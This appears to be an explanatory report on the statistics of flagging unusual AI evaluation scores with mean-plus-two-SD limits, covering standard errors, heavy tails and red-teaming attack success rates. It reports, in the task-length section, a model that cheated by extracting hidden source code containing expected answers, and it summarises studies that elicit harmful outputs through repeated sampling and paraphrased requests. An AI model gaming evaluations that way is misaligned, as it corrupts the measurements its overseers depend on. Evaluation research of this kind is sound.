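# Does the mean plus or minus two standard deviations give valid flags for AI evaluation scores?

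## What is the two-standard-deviation rule, and where does its 95 percent come from?

The two-standard-deviation rule is a simple test for unusual numbers. It flags any value more than two standard deviations from the mean of past values, where the standard deviation measures how widely those values typically scatter. If ordinary values follow the bell-shaped curve called the normal distribution, about 95 percent of them fall within those limits, so the rule wrongly flags roughly one ordinary value in twenty.

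The rule has an obvious use in AI evaluation. Laboratories and outside evaluators test new models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method, and with red-teaming, in which testers try to elicit harmful or forbidden behaviour. Both produce a score, such as the share of tasks the model solved or the share of attacks that worked. Evaluators who have scores from earlier models will want to know whether a new score is unusual. An unusual score may point to a fault in the test software, test questions that leaked into the training data, or a real change in what the model does. But the 5 percent figure comes from the normal curve, so it applies to AI scores only to the extent that they are normally distributed.

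### The rule on six scores

In an invented example, six past models solved 62, 64, 65, 67, 68 and 70 percent of the tasks on a 500-task benchmark. These baseline scores have a mean of 66. Subtracting the mean from each score leaves −4, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 4, and the squares of these differences add up to 42. Dividing 42 by 5, one less than the number of scores, gives 8.4. The square root of 8.4 is the standard deviation (SD), about 2.9 points. Twice that is 5.8, so the limits are 60.2 and 71.8. The rule flags a seventh model that scores 73 but not one that scores 71.

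A flag means that somebody should look at the score, not that something is wrong with it. The rule's coverage is the probability that an ordinary new score falls inside the limits, nominally 95 percent, and its false-flag rate is the remaining 5 percent.

### From the normal curve to 95 percent

The height of a normal curve at a value z standard deviations from the mean is proportional to e^(−z²/2). Because z is measured in standard deviations, the same calculation works for every normal distribution, whatever its mean and SD. The total area under e^(−z²/2) is √(2π), or 2.5066, and the area between z = −2 and z = 2 is 2.3926. The ratio of the second area to the first is 0.9545, so 95.45 percent of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean and 4.55 percent lie outside. Limits that contain exactly 95 percent of values are 1.96 standard deviations from the mean. An evaluator who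 flags changes in only one direction, such as a rise in the success rate of attacks, should expect half as many false flags, about 2.3 percent.

The use of two standard deviations as a cutoff goes back at least to the British statistician Fisher (1925). He gave the deviation exceeded by chance one time in twenty as "1.96 or nearly 2" standard deviations and called it a convenient limit for judging whether a deviation is significant. He calculated that a researcher who follows up every deviation beyond two standard deviations will follow up a false signal about once in 22 trials, compared with once in 370 for three. In the same chapter, he warned that for distributions far from normal, the mean and standard deviation "may be of little or no use".

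The number two was originally chosen for convenience, and not all statisticians use it to flag outliers. The textbook chapter *Identifying outliers* sets the limit at three standard deviations and mentions 2.5 as an accepted variant. It restricts both to roughly symmetric data and says that all such rules are arbitrary. The normal curve gives the false-flag rate for each limit.

### Four conditions

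The 95.45 percent figure depends on four assumptions: the scores are normally distributed, the evaluator knows their true mean and standard deviation, the distribution has not changed, and the evaluator checks only one score.

The shape of a distribution matters most for extreme values. A normal distribution produces a value more than four SDs from the mean about once in 16,000 draws, while a heavy-tailed distribution produces such values more often, sometimes far more often. (Strictly, a tail is heavy if the probability of exceeding a level falls more slowly than any exponential as the level rises.) How much this reduces coverage depends on the particular shape.

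The derivation uses the true mean and standard deviation, but the evaluator in the example has only estimates from six models, 66 and 2.9. Another six models would have given different limits, and with so few scores the difference is not small.

The third assumption, that the population does not change, is a problem for AI scores. Fisher's reasoning treats past observations as a sample from an unchanging population, so a new sample that does not fit must have come from a different one. But developers release new models because they expect them to do better than the old ones. A distribution that changes over time or between model versions is called non-stationary, and a flag on a non-stationary score may reflect only ordinary progress.

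Some methods don't require normally distributed scores but still require exchangeable ones, meaning that the scores' joint distribution is the same in any order, so the order carries no information. If the six baseline scores and a seventh are exchangeable, the seventh has a one in seven chance of being the highest, leaving ties aside. The scores are not exchangeable if every model beats its predecessor, because the newest score is then always the highest.

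The chance of at least one false flag also rises with the number of checks. It is 37 percent when the rule is applied to ten independent benchmarks (1 − 0.9545¹⁰) and 61 percent with twenty. One model's scores on different benchmarks tend to move together, so the real figures will differ, but the chance will still rise as benchmarks are added. The same problem affects rankings. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluation results, re-analysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

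Authors who have not verified that their errors are normal should report a "2-sigma error bar" in preference to a 96 percent confidence interval, according to a machine-learning conference checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026). The checklist concerns error bars, but the same distinction between a width and a probability applies to flags. Finding that a score is more than two SDs from the baseline mean takes only arithmetic, but calling it a one-in-twenty event is a claim about the world that needs all four assumptions.

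### New scores and baseline members

The limits also have to be calculated without the score being tested, because this report treats the two-SD rule as a test of a new score against earlier ones. In the example, 73 lay 2.4 SDs above the mean of a baseline that did not include it. If the evaluator adds 73 to the record before checking all seven scores for outliers, the mean rises to 67, the SD rises to 3.7, and the limits widen to 59.5 and 74.5. Then 73 is only 1.6 SDs above the mean and is no longer flagged. Statisticians call this masking, where an extreme score inflates the SD so much that the rule misses that score or others.

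Experiments with AI scores support this. *DualEval* (2026), which describes a method for rating models and test items together, planted false successes in real evaluation data by making weak models appear to solve hard items. It then used detectors to find results far above the fitted model's predictions. A detector fitted to clean earlier data found the planted results more reliably than one fitted to the contaminated data, across coding, mathematics and miscellaneous tasks, though the second still did better than chance.

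### Three spreads with one name

The 2.9 points in the example are the standard deviation of scores across model versions. Evaluators also use the term for two other quantities, and confusing the three does far more harm than rounding 1.96 to 2.

One is the spread across items within a single model. If a model solves 66 percent of the 500 tasks, its scores are ones and zeros with a standard deviation of √(0.66 × 0.34) = 0.47, or 47 percentage points. Adding more tasks will not shrink this spread. Part of it reflects real differences in what a model is good at. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for second-language education, tested nine models on twelve competencies, and all nine performed unevenly across them.

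The other is the standard error, the uncertainty of one model's overall score that comes from testing it on a limited number of items or runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, pictures the questions as a random draw from an endless supply of similar ones. The standard error is then the spread across items divided by the square root of their number, and for pass-or-fail items it takes the binomial form

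SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the pass rate and n the number of items. For 66 percent on 500 tasks it comes to 2.1 points. The shared name is no accident, since the standard error is itself a standard deviation, that of the average score over repeated draws of questions, as Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) explains in plainer language.

Small tests have large standard errors. At a pass rate of 50 percent on 50 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of 7.1 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives about 14, so the 95 percent interval runs from 36 to 64 percent. This interval is approximate, and *Position* (2025) argues against normal-theory error bars for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items, using a 20-question test as one of its examples. The problem is clearest at the ends of the scale, where a model with 20 correct answers out of 20 gets a standard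 error of zero. Near the middle, plus or minus 14 points is a fair rough guide for a 50-task test.

The simple formula can also give a standard error that is far too small, because it treats every question as independent and many tests ask several questions about one passage. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test of this kind, Miller reported a standard error of 1.34 points when he accounted for the grouping and 0.44 points when he did not.

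What the standard error should include depends on what is being measured. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (a model's performance on the fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (its performance on the wider universe of similar questions). Luck in the choice of questions affects only generalized accuracy. In Miller's illustration, the model's chance of solving a task is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a third of the variance comes from the choice of questions and two thirds from randomness in the answers. On 50 tasks, the interval is then about plus or minus 11 points for benchmark accuracy and 14 for generalized accuracy. Repeated runs on the same tasks can push the first towards zero but can't bring the second below about 8.

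### Why one spread cannot stand in for another

The three spreads measure different things. If an evaluator wrongly used the spread across items for the invented benchmark, the limits would run from −29 to 161 percent, and no score could ever be flagged.

Limits based on the standard error fail in the opposite direction. If the same six baseline scores came from a benchmark of 5,000 tasks, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the limits would be 1.3 points either side of 66. Four of the six scores would fall outside them, even though nothing is wrong with those models. The standard error measures how precisely the benchmark estimates one model's score, so adding tasks shrinks it without reducing the real differences between models.

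Suppose the evaluator keeps the version limits of 60.2 and 71.8 but tests a new model on only 50 freshly chosen tasks. An ordinary model with a true pass rate of 66 percent would score outside those limits about 46 percent of the time, because the limits come from 500-task scores, which vary less than 50-task scores.

The spread across versions is the right starting point for judging whether a model is unusual among models. In a related case, machine-learning notes from the University of Edinburgh suggest using the standard deviation of the models' performances, rather than a standard error on the mean, to show how much a future fit will typically vary from average performance. The standard error is the right tool for judging whether two models really scored differently, preferably in a paired form that compares them question by question. Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between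 the question scores of frontier models. With a correlation of 0.5, two models near 66 percent on the same 500 tasks need a gap of about 4.2 points to differ significantly in a paired comparison, against 5.9 in an unpaired one.

### A borrowed convention

The two-SD rule is a convention from general statistics that an evaluator may adopt, but calling it standard practice in AI evaluation would go too far. The guidance from NIST and Anthropic covers the uncertainty of scores and the differences between them. It does not use the spread of older models' scores to set limits for a new model.

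Documented schemes for grading and monitoring models set their thresholds in other ways. MLCommons, an industry body that runs benchmarks, grades the safety of AI systems by comparing them with a reference model. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) rates a system as moderate-high risk if its percentage of unsafe responses is two to four times the reference model's, and as high risk if it is more than four times. The successor, *AILuminate* (2025), also uses multiples of a reference, with cut-offs at 0.5, 1.5 and 3. These ratios don't involve a standard deviation and have no associated false-flag rate.

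Public trackers that watch a model for decline come closer to the idea of a flag. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a news item, describes a daily run of Anthropic's coding agent on 50 programming tasks, with a flag for statistically significant drops. Because this compares the agent with its own earlier results, the main obstacle is the noise of a 50-task test, which weekly and monthly totals reduce. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* describes a tracker that combines results across days. Each day it takes the median score, measures the drop from the average to date, subtracts a small allowance and adds the result to a running total. It raises a flag once that total has risen far enough above its lowest point.

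## Are AI benchmark and red-teaming scores heavy-tailed?

The answer depends on the kind of score. Pass rates and attack success rates cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense because they are percentages, bounded by 0 and 100. They can still be badly skewed near either end. Some other quantities have no upper limit, or vary so much below one that the normal curve is a poor starting point. These include the probability that a particular prompt draws a harmful answer, the length of task a model can complete, and the total cost of its errors.

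Most published evidence on tails is about how one model's results vary from prompt to prompt, where evaluators can collect thousands of data points. The two-SD rule depends on how scores vary from model to model, and each model provides only one data point for that.

### What the bounds at 0 and 100 do

A percentage always has a finite standard deviation, unlike some heavy-tailed quantities. If scores average m percent, their standard deviation is at most √(m(100 − m)), which is 50 points when m is 50 and about 10 points when m is 1.

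The measurement error of a percentage score is also close to normal when the test has many items and the score is far from 0 and 100 percent, because the score is an average over them. A model with a true pass rate of 66 percent on 500 independent tasks will score more than two standard errors from 66 percent about 4.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.55 percent for a normal distribution.

The normal approximation gets worse as the success rate nears zero. Suppose attacks on a model succeed 1 percent of the time. In 500 independent attempts, the expected number of successes is 5 and two standard errors are about 4.4, so the evaluator flags 0 successes or 10 or more. The exact probabilities of these results are 0.7 percent and 3.1 percent, while the normal curve gives 2.3 percent on each side. With only 50 attempts, the evaluator flags two or more successes, which happens 8.9 percent of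 the time, and no result is low enough to flag.

Longer tests fix this, but they don't make scores normally distributed across models. In a hypothetical red-teaming baseline, attacks succeed against six past models 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 2 and 7 percent of the time. The mean is 2 and the SD is 2.5, so the limits run from −3 to 7 percent. Because the lower limit is below zero, a seventh model that scores zero gets no flag, even if the score is due to a fault in the harness, the software that runs the attacks. On a nearly solved benchmark, the upper limit can exceed 100 percent, in which case a perfect score gets no flag.

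One remedy is to work with log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper or lower bound. For the same six models, two-SD limits calculated on that scale and converted back run from 0.16 to 8.8 percent, so both limits are now possible scores. But a score of exactly zero has log-odds of minus infinity, so it would always produce a flag, which is wrong for a short test where zeros are common.

Real models can differ by much more than those six. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports how often ten models exceeded a length threshold on the same distribution of prompts. The probabilities ranged from 0.39 percent for Qwen3-14B to 100 percent for Phi-4-reasoning, so a mean and SD would summarize that baseline poorly.

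### How much harm probabilities vary between prompts

An attack success rate is an average over prompts, and the prompts can differ greatly. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that a randomly sampled answer from a model shows a specified unwanted behaviour. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied this probability using 313 plainly worded harmful requests and five open models. They first generated one answer to each request by always choosing the most likely next word. They then sampled 10,000 answers per request and had an automated judge rate how harmful each one was.

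| Model | Requests with a harmful likeliest-word answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If a request has elicitation probability p, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 10,000 is 1 − (1 − p)^10,000, which is 63 percent when p is one in ten thousand. The number of failing requests kept rising with more samples, so many of them must have very small but non-zero elicitation probabilities. A single answer per request can also hide a difference between models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie at 1.6 percent in the table's first column but are ten percentage points apart in the second.

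Mistakes by the judge could inflate the second column. A judge that wrongly marked one safe answer in ten thousand as unsafe would, through those errors alone, produce a hit on 63 percent of requests. But if the judge errs equally often on every model's answers, its false-alarm rate cannot be much above one in 50,000, because a higher rate would have produced hits on more than the 17.9 percent of requests seen for Olmo-3-7B. An error rate that small cannot explain the 74 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

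The wording of a request also greatly affects how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 requests, 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. They estimated the resulting probabilities by sampling from an altered model that gives harmful answers more often and reweighting the results. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability rose from about one in 8 million to 28 percent under the most harmful paraphrase. This is the largest of 25 changes, so the typical one is smaller, and 10,000 direct samples are too few to confirm a probability of one in 8 million. Still, shifts of several orders of magnitude were common enough that rewording a small red-teaming set between versions could change the score substantially even if the model stayed the same.

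Some red-teaming scores record the worst prompt instead of the average, so they depend on how many prompts the evaluator tries. If F(t) is the share of prompts with an elicitation probability of at most t, the chance that the worst of n independent prompts exceeds t is 1 − F(t)^n. When one prompt in a thousand exceeds t, that chance is about 10 percent with 100 prompts and 63 percent with 1,000. Worst-case scores from test sets of different sizes therefore do not belong in the same baseline for flags. Angell and colleagues, building on Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare behaviours, used a random 30 percent of their paraphrases to predict the worst cases among the rest quite accurately. A random split makes the two parts similar, but an evaluator can't count on that similarity with a new model or new users.

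### A tail that lies near zero

The best-known claim of a heavy tail in this field concerns very small success rates. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examines why the average failure rate over a set of problems often falls only as a power of k, the number of attempts at each problem. If a model solves a single problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, or roughly e^(−kp), which falls exponentially and therefore much faster.

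Their explanation is that the set contains enough problems with tiny values of p. Suppose the density of p near zero is C·p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. For large k, the average failure rate is then approximately

∫ C·p^(b−1)·e^(−kp) dp = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a fixed number for any given b. Each problem still yields exponentially fast, but the hardest ones take over the average as k grows. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the average implies a power law in the density near zero.

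They found power-law-like tails of this kind for Pythia language models on 128 mathematics problems and for most of the frontier systems they examined on 159 harmful prompts. Llama 3 8B was the exception because attackers broke it on every prompt within the allowed attempts, leaving no group of very resistant prompts to produce a power law. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same link between small success rates and repeated attempts, which supports the derivation but adds no evidence that the tails exist.

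A tail near zero consists of problems the model almost never solves, not surprisingly high scores, and it may produce no flags. For example, success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent satisfy the condition above with b = 1. Their mean is 50 and their SD is 28.9, so the two-SD limits are about −8 and 108, and every score falls inside them.

Scores can be heavy-tailed if the evaluator reports the number of attempts a model needs to succeed. A model needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once. This number exceeds x when p is below 1/x, which for large x has probability (C/b)·x^(−b), so 1/p has a power-law tail with no upper limit. If b is 2 or less, the distribution of 1/p has no finite standard deviation. An evaluator can still calculate an SD from a sample, but it won't converge as more problems are added. The two-SD rule can therefore fail for numbers of attempts even if it works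 for the same results reported as percentages.

Biroli (2026) disputes the power law in *Escaping Alignment*, a study of repeated attacks on open models, and argues that success rates across prompts are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal curve. The lower tail of a log-normal distribution falls faster than any power of p, so there is no fixed exponent b. When curves were fitted to the first 100 attempts and tested on up to 10,000, the log-normal predictions were typically within a factor of about 1.2 of the observed failure rate on two models. Predictions from a curve with a power-law tail were off by factors of about 1.7 and 2. On one of the models, both curves predicted equally well up to about 300 attempts, so an experiment with fewer attempts could not have distinguished them.

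Both sides find a very wide spread, which matters more for flags than their disagreement does. Biroli's fitted law for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct puts the median prompt's rate at 1.2 percent and the middle 95 percent of prompts between 0.04 and 39 percent. If the log-normal account is right, two-SD limits would work well for comparing prompts when set on the logarithms of the rates, but not on the raw rates. The absolute rates are less certain than the shape of the distribution. A blind human check on a smaller model from the same family found that only 14 percent of the answers the study's main automated judge had marked harmful really were.

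### Average risk and the worst 5 percent

If a few prompts account for most of the harm, two models with the same average could differ in their worst cases. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) looked for such differences among eleven models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three AI judges rated each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability. The researchers combined the ratings into a harm score H between 0 and 1 and converted it to a log-risk, −log(1 − H). They then compared each model's mean log-risk with its mean over the worst 5 percent of prompts (about 45).

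Their abstract says that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but the pairs with the closest means in their results do not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro have mean log-risks of 0.45 and 0.46 and worst-5-percent averages of 3.78 and 3.50. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-Chat have means of 1.21 and 1.30 and tail averages of 5.29 and 5.73, and the 95 percent interval for that tail gap includes zero. The two measures rank the eleven models identically except for one swap between neighbours. The tail average separates some models with similar means, but only slightly, so an evaluator using only the mean would have missed little in this case.

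The logarithmic scale also contributes to the long tail. A harm score of 0.99 becomes a log-risk of 4.6, and 0.999 becomes 6.9, so a difference of less than one percentage point turns into 2.3 units. On the original 0-to-1 scale, ten of the eleven models have worst-5-percent averages between 0.96 and 0.998. The logarithm is a reasonable choice if near-certain harm is much worse than probable harm, but Abhishek and colleagues describe their scores as rankings of risk, not calibrated probabilities.

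### Severity ratings and totals

Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, collected severity ratings for 21 open models' answers to 10,000 questions, from 0 for a correct answer to 4 for outright fabrication, in half-point steps. A stretched exponential, which can fall more slowly than an ordinary exponential, fit the ratings best for 13 models. A power law with a cut-off fit best for four models, an ordinary exponential for four, and a pure power law for none.

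Wang concedes that a scale with eight possible ratings above zero cannot support a claim about heavy tails in the strict sense, and uses the term only to mean that the tail falls more slowly than an exponential over those eight ratings. Even this looser result depends on where the tail is set to start. When each model had its own starting point, larger conventional (dense) models had flatter tails, with a correlation of −0.56 between size and steepness. When the starting point was fixed at 1.5 for every model, larger models had steeper tails, with a correlation of +0.84.

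The sum of ratings over a fixed set of questions is also bounded, and its measurement error will be close to normal if the questions are many and independent. But a sum of actual losses, such as money or hours spent on repairs, has no upper limit, and a single error can dominate it. Wang points out that a wrong date and a fabricated court ruling have consequences that differ by orders of magnitude, yet a four-point scale can put them at most 3.5 points apart. Bounded ratings therefore make scores less prone to extreme values partly by discarding the most important differences between errors. An evaluator who switches from ratings to losses should not expect the old limits to remain valid.

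### Task lengths

The length of task a model can complete also has no upper bound. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, reports a 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes half the time.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended on how it treated runs in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting those runs as failures gave 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

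The last interval extends 58 hours below the estimate and more than 11,300 above it. Without the cheating runs, METR had no data on several informative long tasks, so the remaining results could rule out a short horizon but hardly a very long one. Treating this interval as plus or minus 1.96 standard errors would give a standard error of about 2,900 hours and a lower two-standard-error limit of minus 5,700 hours.

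Taking logarithms often reduces the skew in task lengths. METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350. The range extends by a factor of 2.16 in each direction, so it is lopsided in minutes but symmetrical on a log scale. For Sol, the factors are 5.5 downwards and 160 upwards, so the interval stays skewed even after taking logarithms. METR considers none of the three Sol figures robust. They also concern the error in measuring one model, so they are not evidence that horizons are heavy-tailed across models. A baseline SD cannot account for an error this large, and a flag on such a score would reflect how cheating was treated at least as much as the model's ability.

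### How to check a tail

A quantile plot is one simple way to check for heavy tails. The evaluator sorts the scores and plots each one against the value expected at that rank under a normal distribution. Normal data lie near a straight line. If the largest scores curve above the line and the smallest curve below it, both tails are heavier than normal.

Another plot shows the share of scores above x, with that share on a log scale. An exponential tail gives a straight line, a lighter tail bends down and a heavier one flattens out. If x is on a log scale too, a power-law tail gives a straight line instead.

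The mean excess is more sensitive to the type of tail. To calculate it, the evaluator averages the amount by which scores above a threshold u exceed u, then repeats this for higher thresholds. As u rises, the average stays constant for an exponential tail and falls for a normal one. For percentages spread evenly between 0 and 100, it is (100 − u)/2, which falls to zero at u = 100. For a power law in which the chance of exceeding x is proportional to x^(−a), with a above 1, it is u/(a − 1), which rises with u.

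A more formal approach fits a curve to the amounts y by which scores exceed a high threshold:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ, the tail index, sets the shape. A positive ξ means a power-law tail, zero means an exponential tail, and a negative ξ means a tail with a fixed endpoint. The index does not identify every heavy-tailed distribution, since a log-normal distribution has an index of zero but is still heavy-tailed in the strict sense.

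Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, shows how easily this approach goes wrong with AI scores. An automated classifier scored the toxicity of answers from four open models between 0 and 1, on 30,000 prompts each. The raw scores gave tail indices between 0.91 and 1.21, which would mean extremely heavy tails, but the curve fitted badly for three of the four models because the scores of their most toxic answers piled up just below 1. Zhou got an acceptable fit for all four models after converting the scores to log-odds and using a higher threshold, and the indices then lay between −0.18 and 0.

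Zhou concludes that the heavy tails were an artefact of the ceiling. This is right about the fitted index, but the transformation does not remove the spread. An exponential tail in the log-odds is a power-law tail in the odds, so an evaluator who flags on the raw scale still faces scores that differ by large factors until they approach the ceiling. The log-odds scale therefore seems safer for setting limits.

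The choice of threshold can also mislead. Zhou compared model pairs at five thresholds. One pair appeared to have different tails at only one threshold, and the difference was within the noise. Pooling scores from a period of rapid change can make them look heavy-tailed even if each version's scores were normally distributed.

### Why a few dozen scores cannot settle it

Tail estimates need far more data than averages. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, Zhou added noise to a model's inputs and the tail index rose from 0.69 to 0.97, with a good fit in both cases. With 30,000 prompts, the two indices were 0.907 and 0.916. The pilot had only 100 scores above the threshold in each condition, and the apparent effect was almost entirely sampling noise.

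The standard error of the index is about (1 + ξ)/√n, where n counts only the scores above the threshold. Zhou calculates that an evaluator needs at least 1,570 such scores from each tail to detect a difference of 0.10 between two tails with 80 percent probability. With a threshold at the 95th percentile, that means about 31,400 prompts per model. Large automated evaluations can include that many prompts, but no laboratory has thousands of comparable past models.

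Suppose an evaluator has scores from 40 past models and treats the top ten as the tail. If the true tail index is zero, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.32, and the 95 percent interval runs from −0.62 to 0.62. An index of −0.62 means the distribution has a hard upper limit, while 0.62 means its standard deviation is infinite. Even this interval is optimistic, because the standard error formula is only accurate for large samples.

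The same shortage limits the plots. There is a 67 percent chance that none of 40 independent scores from one distribution comes from its top 1 percent. A baseline of six has a 74 percent chance of containing nothing from the most extreme 5 percent, the part of the distribution that determines how often the two-SD rule raises a false flag. An evaluator with so few models cannot tell from the scores which scale is right and has to choose it based on what the score measures, using log-odds for percentages near 0 or 100 and logarithms for task lengths.

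## How much of the 95 percent survives a heavy tail?

Nearly all of the 95 percent survives if the limits stay at two standard deviations and the evaluator counts the flags on both sides together. For several common heavy-tailed distributions, total coverage stays within two percentage points of the normal figure, and some of them produce fewer false flags than the normal distribution. Heavy tails cause problems when the evaluator looks at only one side, moves the limits out to three standard deviations, or checks many scores at once.

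The calculations below assume that the evaluator knows the true mean and SD. Estimating them from a few past models adds a separate error, which a later section covers.

### Six distributions compared

| Distribution | Coverage at 2 SD | Flagged below | Flagged above | Flagged at 3 SD, both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.4% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.27% |
| Laplace | 94.1% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
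| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 95.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Exponential | 95.0% | 0% | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| Log-normal, log-SD 1 | 96.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| Pareto, index 3 | 97.0% | 0% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

The Laplace distribution is two exponential curves back to back. Student's t looks like a bell curve but has power-law tails, and with 3 degrees of freedom the chance of exceeding a large x falls as x^(−3). The Pareto distribution has the same kind of tail on one side only. The exponential and Laplace distributions have heavier tails than the normal distribution, but they are borderline cases under the strict definition of a heavy tail because their tails fall exactly as fast as an exponential.

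The exponential case takes only a few lines to derive. Set the mean to 1, so that the density is e^(−x) for x above zero. The average of x² is then ∫ x²·e^(−x) dx = 2, the variance is 2 − 1² = 1, and the SD is also 1. The two-SD limits are −1 and 3. No score can fall below −1, and the chance of a score above 3 is

∫ from 3 to ∞ of e^(−x) dx = e^(−3) = 0.0498.

Coverage is therefore 95.0 percent. At three SDs the upper limit moves to 4, and the flagged share is e^(−4), or 1.8 percent.

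A t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom has a variance of 3. Dividing by the SD, √3, gives a variable u that measures distance from the mean in standard deviations, with density

g(u) = 2/(π(1 + u²)²).

The integral of 1/(1 + u²)² is half of u/(1 + u²) + arctan u, which the reader can confirm by differentiating. The coverage of limits k standard deviations either side of the mean is then

C(k) = (2/π)·[k/(1 + k²) + arctan k].

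For k = 2, the bracket is 0.4 + 1.1071, and coverage is 95.9 percent. For k = 3, it is 0.3 + 1.2490, and coverage is 98.6 percent, so the three-standard-deviation rule flags 1.4 percent of ordinary scores.

### Why the total barely moves

The inflated SD that causes masking also reduces the total share of scores flagged, because it widens the limits. Suppose a benchmark's scores follow a normal curve with mean 50 and SD 3, except that one model in a hundred scores 20 or 80, with equal probability. Those rare scores add 0.01 × 30² = 9 to the variance, slightly more than all the others together. The SD rises from 3 to 4.2, and the limits move from 6 points either side of the mean to 8.5. The rule then flags all the extreme scores but only 0.5 percent of the rest. In total it flags 1.5 percent of scores, a third of what it would flag if all the scores followed a normal curve.

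The density curves also show why the t distribution produces fewer flags than a normal distribution with the same SD. The t density is higher than the normal out to 0.63 SDs from the mean, lower from 0.63 to 2.78, and higher again beyond that. Taleb (2020) calls these regions the body, shoulders and tails in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*. The two-SD limit falls in the shoulders. Between 2 and 2.78 SDs, the t distribution has 1.7 percentage points less probability than the normal, and beyond 2.78 it has 1.2 points more, so it flags half a percentage point fewer scores in total.

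A limit of about 2.1 SDs flags the same share of scores under the heavy-tailed distribution as under the normal one. The usual limit of two is close to this by luck, since Fisher chose it using only the normal curve.

The agreement also holds for milder tails. The two-SD rule falsely flags 4.9 percent of scores from a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, and 4.7 percent with 4. The share falls further as the tail gets heavier and approaches zero as the degrees of freedom approach 2, where the SD becomes infinite.

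This coverage does not make the rule a good detector. In the benchmark example, the enlarged SD causes the rule to miss a score of 57, which lies 2.3 SDs above the mean of the non-extreme majority. Coverage holds up because the rule has become less sensitive. Limits based on the median are one attempt to avoid this tradeoff.

### False flags on one side

Total coverage hides the effect of skew. An evaluator who watches only for rises, as one might with attack success rates, expects 2.3 percent of scores to be falsely flagged. The rate is 5.0 percent if the scores follow an exponential distribution, 3.7 percent for the log-normal and 3.0 percent for the Pareto.

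An evaluator who watches only for drops in score gets no flags, true or false, from these three distributions. For example, the lowest possible exponential score, zero, is only one SD below the mean. The red-teaming baseline in the previous section had the same problem because its lower limit was below zero. On a nearly solved benchmark, the skew is usually toward low scores, so the false flags are all low scores.

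Jones (2019), in *A note on detecting statistical outliers in psychophysical data*, makes the same criticism of the rule's use in perception experiments. Limits at equal distances from the mean assume symmetry, so they mark genuine values as outliers when the data are skewed. For log-normal scores, setting the limits on the logarithms splits the false flags evenly between the two tails, as with normal scores.

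### Flags that look worse than they are

With a heavy tail, ordinary scores that cross the limit also tend to land farther beyond it. Normal scores above two SDs exceed the limit by 0.37 of an SD on average, compared with 1.0 for the exponential, 1.1 for the t distribution and 1.9 for the Pareto. This weakens the reasonable practice of dismissing scores that barely cross the limit and investigating those far beyond it, because distance separates false flags from real ones much less reliably than it does under a normal curve.

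If scores follow a normal distribution, one four SDs above the mean occurs about once in 32,000 draws, so a fault or a real change in the model seems the only sensible explanation, but if they follow an exponential distribution, a score that high occurs about once in 150 draws.

Some textbooks recommend moving to three SDs, but this has the same problem. It reduces false flags for every distribution in the table, but an evaluator who expects one false flag in 370 scores gets between one in 55 and one in 72 from the five non-normal shapes, five to seven times as many. The distributions happen to agree at two SDs but already differ at three.

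### The worst cases

The six distributions are only examples, but Chebyshev's inequality bounds the coverage for any shape, using only the mean and SD. Let q be the share of scores at least k standard deviations (σ) from the mean. Each of these scores has a squared distance from the mean of at least k²σ², and the other squared distances are at least zero, so the average squared distance, σ², is at least q·k²σ². Therefore q ≤ 1/k². At two SDs, at most 25 percent of scores lie at or beyond the limits, so at least 75 percent lie between them.

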